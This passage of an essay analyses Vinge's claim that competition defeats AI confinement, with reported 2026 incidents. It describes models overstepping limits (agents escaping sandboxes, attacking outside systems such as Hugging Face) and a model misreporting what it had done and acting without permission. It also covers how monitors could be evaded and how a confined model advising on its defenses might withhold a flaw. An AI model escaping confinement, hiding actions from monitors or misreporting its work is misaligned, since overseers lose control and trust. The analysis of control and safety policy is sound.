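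The word "merely" is hard to defend, though. If the leading builder obeys a ban and the next one is a year behind, the ban delays the machine by a year, which people might use to learn how to make such machines safe. The delay could be longer if the second builder had been copying the first, because a leader who stops leaves less to copy. Vinge himself remarks elsewhere in the paper that in the modern world "losers take on the winners' tricks".

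The word "first" is a problem for Vinge as well. Reaching a technology first is an advantage if the technology serves whoever has it, and Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool. If all the competitors believed him, they would expect the winner only to be the first to lose control. It is then unclear why governments "in deadly fear" of such machines would keep building them.

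Developers might build unrestricted machines, even if they feared them, because they expected others to build them anyway. Suppose two companies each believe that an unrestricted machine carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would ruin them both, whichever of them releases it. A company that is sure its rival will go ahead avoids little of that risk by holding back, and it loses its customers. If it is sure the rival will hold back, holding back avoids the whole 5 percent. What either company should do therefore depends heavily on what it knows about the other, as well as on how much it fears the machine.

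In November 2026 the two leading American developers apparently knew rather little about each other. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that the head of OpenAI said he didn't know about his rival's safety practices. He thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, and he called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" bad. The uncertainty is presumably worse between countries. According to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), President Trump rejected proposed limits on AI because they would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. This is Vinge's argument about bans, with China as the "someone else" who would get the technology first.

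Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable result of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but added that "we are the initiators" and can still influence how it begins. He compared this to setting off an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

### Confinement that everyone has to practice

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, give the fullest account of why captors would loosen their own restrictions. They argue that the owners of an oracle would be tempted to let it act for itself. High-speed trading programs already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. The operators of some missile defenses had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The American military wanted to move eventually from weapons that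 wait for a human order to weapons that people only supervise. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the same shift wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters.

People might also be tempted to free a dangerous machine for reasons unrelated to business or war. The survey credits James Miller with observing that a dying person who cared most about staying alive might reasonably do so for a small chance of a cure. Others might free one because they thought an advanced mind deserved to be free.

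In an online discussion, someone proposed keeping AI as a tool, with little understanding of people and no access to the Internet. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the survey, agreed that this should contain it in most cases. He wrote that strict boxing would be enough if everyone practiced it, but only then, so people also need methods for machines that act more freely.

If Vinge is right, the number of captors matters. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of keeping their machines confined, and the chances are independent, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time. With fifty developers, the figure is about 8 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because companies copy one another. A common standard could make them all more careful, but they could also become less careful if one developer abandoned the standard and succeeded.

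Sotala's "only if everyone" condition fits cases where a single escape would be catastrophic. It is too strict for lesser accidents, such as a machine breaking into another company's computers. Preventing one of those does some good whatever rival developers do, and if half the careless developers became careful, there would be roughly half as many accidents.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that designers could build a machine that never thinks of bad actions, instead of one with a filter that blocks them or goals that reject them. Sotala found this interesting. It would be more convenient than a long list of prohibitions, but competition could still work against it if the missing thoughts were profitable. For example, a machine with no understanding of people could design an engine but would negotiate poorly.

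### Safety as a condition of sale, of law or of agreement

Competition doesn't always favor the more dangerous product. An aircraft manufacturer could save a lot of money by skipping safety tests, but regulators wouldn't let airlines carry passengers in the untested planes. Manufacturers still compete fiercely, mostly to meet the standard at the lowest cost.

Customers can impose such a condition without any regulator, as OpenAI's experience with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. A business that lets an agent use its files and accounts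 would dislike both traits. In those respects the more dangerous model was also the worse product, contrary to what Vinge assumed.

Buyers reward safety only where they can see the danger and would suffer from it. They have less reason to pay to protect strangers. If the danger is a side effect that nobody has noticed, as in Vinge's symposium text, the customer is satisfied and recommends the product.

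The law can make developers pay for harm to strangers. In November 2026, TheWrap reports, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems adequately. OpenAI disputes this. If such suits succeed, weak confinement will become more expensive. Liability is much less useful against human extinction, which Vinge considered possible, because nobody would be left to collect damages. California courts also have little power over developers in other countries.

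Rivals can also agree on limits. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it relies on the industry to regulate itself. The accord is weak protection against a competitor who decides to cheat, although a public promise makes cheating more embarrassing.

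### Captors who began with the door open

Vinge's captors start with a locked house and allow a little data through. AI developers have mostly given their products more access from the beginning, because customers wanted it. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for errands such as ordering groceries. By late 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, many of the company's recent models powered agents that browsed and used apps for people. Developers gave this access without a machine having to persuade them, which fits the argument from competition much better than the story of the house.

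OpenAI now uses Vinge's two kinds of confinement at different stages. While it trains and tests a model, it relies most on *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments, and on monitoring. As more people get access to the model, first employees and then the public, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Physical confinement is therefore strongest while the model is least useful to customers. Once the model is in use, much of the protection comes from something like confinement by rules, which Vinge expected competition to weaken.

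The training stage offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live Internet access. It built what Engadget describes as an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practice browsing without touching a real site. The company considers the live Internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. If that is correct, captors lose very little by keeping this strict restriction and have no competitive reason to drop it. But the restriction works in training because nobody depends on the results of practice errands, whereas a customer who wants an agent to buy a train ticket needs it to have a live connection.

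### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were running without the usual safety guardrails, because the company expected the sandbox to hold them, and that a software flaw let them out. In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given it limited Internet access. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

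Other companies had similar trouble. Business Standard describes a series of disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that models had attacked outside systems or taken other unsanctioned actions on them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organizations during misconfigured tests. Engadget includes Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

In these cases, the agents used connections that people had left open by mistake or didn't know about, and they did so during testing or training, without years of planning. As far as the companies have said, no agent persuaded a person to release it, and no captor followed advice that had a hidden side effect. The agents therefore don't look much like Vinge's prisoner, though they fit the magazine version, in which the prisoner finds "a way to escape", better than the symposium version. The incidents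 are weak evidence that confinement is *intrinsically* impractical, since engineers can repair a faulty configuration.

The incidents give some support to the premise that a machine will try to get past its limits. They also show that expert captors make elementary mistakes even when they have every reason to be careful. In July OpenAI in effect relied on one wall, and it has since written that nobody should depend on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

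After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections between its training systems and the Internet but kept some for routine purposes, such as keeping logs and checking identities. When it later set agents to look for weaknesses, they found them in almost all of these services. A working computer system evidently has outside connections unrelated to the answers its owners want from it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its networks further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that there was no route to the Internet "that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's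 actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

One part of the response does resemble the story of the house. OpenAI asked teams of its strongest models how its defenses might fail, then rebuilt those defenses partly on what they found. It was taking advice about confinement from the kind of machine it wanted to confine, as Good had hoped people would. A model trying to escape could report most of the flaws it found and withhold one. There is no sign that any model did so, and the advice seems to have been sound. The outside reviewers offer some protection against this, much as Drexler's varied checkers would, provided the reviewers don't rely on the same models.

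### Pauses and withheld releases

Competition does not always keep a leading developer from stopping work while its rivals continue. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that around the same time it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. The company paused again in September and resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

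Late in September OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required this, and the model was more capable than the ones the company was selling. OpenAI also ruled out a 2026 stock market listing, citing safety, although Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Anthropic has shown some restraint too. A spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

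This is good evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution. Vinge wrote only that competition would *favor* the more dangerous models, and a tendency can have several exceptions. An 11-day pause is 3 percent of a year, so a company with a lead of a few months could pause that long and still be ahead. The pauses also came after agents had reached systems they shouldn't have. OpenAI said it would focus on making its future models safer, while expecting them to be even more capable.

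Self-interest might explain much of the caution. Another public break-in could have driven away OpenAI's customers and brought more lawsuits, so stopping for eleven days may have been cheaper than continuing. This suggests that competition can reward careful captors when accidents are visible and the blame is clear. But a machine that behaved well until it no longer needed its captors would cause no earlier accident to warn them or for competitors to point to.

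Withholding a release also sacrifices less than it appears to. Mills reports a debate, inside the companies and beyond, about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use. A developer that did this could still use its model for research, including research on a successor, and so keep much of the competitive benefit. A model with a few hundred users is easier to watch than one with millions, but Anthropic's spokesperson rightly said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Vinge thought confinement would fail even for a machine that could talk only to its masters. Some of Mills's sources thought companies should go further and stop training new models entirely, and employees told her they feared that executives would put profits first.

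On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers restrain themselves collectively (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would promise not to take their models past common limits until they could understand and monitor them better. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. This might reduce the "fog of war", since a company is more likely to hold back if it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

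Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and OpenAI has published scores of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. (Textbook perplexity can't go below one, so these must be on some other scale.) Rivals could compare this single number early in a model's development. But reinforcement learning can later add a great deal of ability that perplexity doesn't measure. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable agent, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

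Altman endorsed the plan, though he had said in September that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible because a company can take precautions alone and still find them easier to take if others do too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* also reports Pachocki's warning that AI could begin to speed up its own development as early as 2027. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, so for now a competitor could endorse the idea without slowing down.
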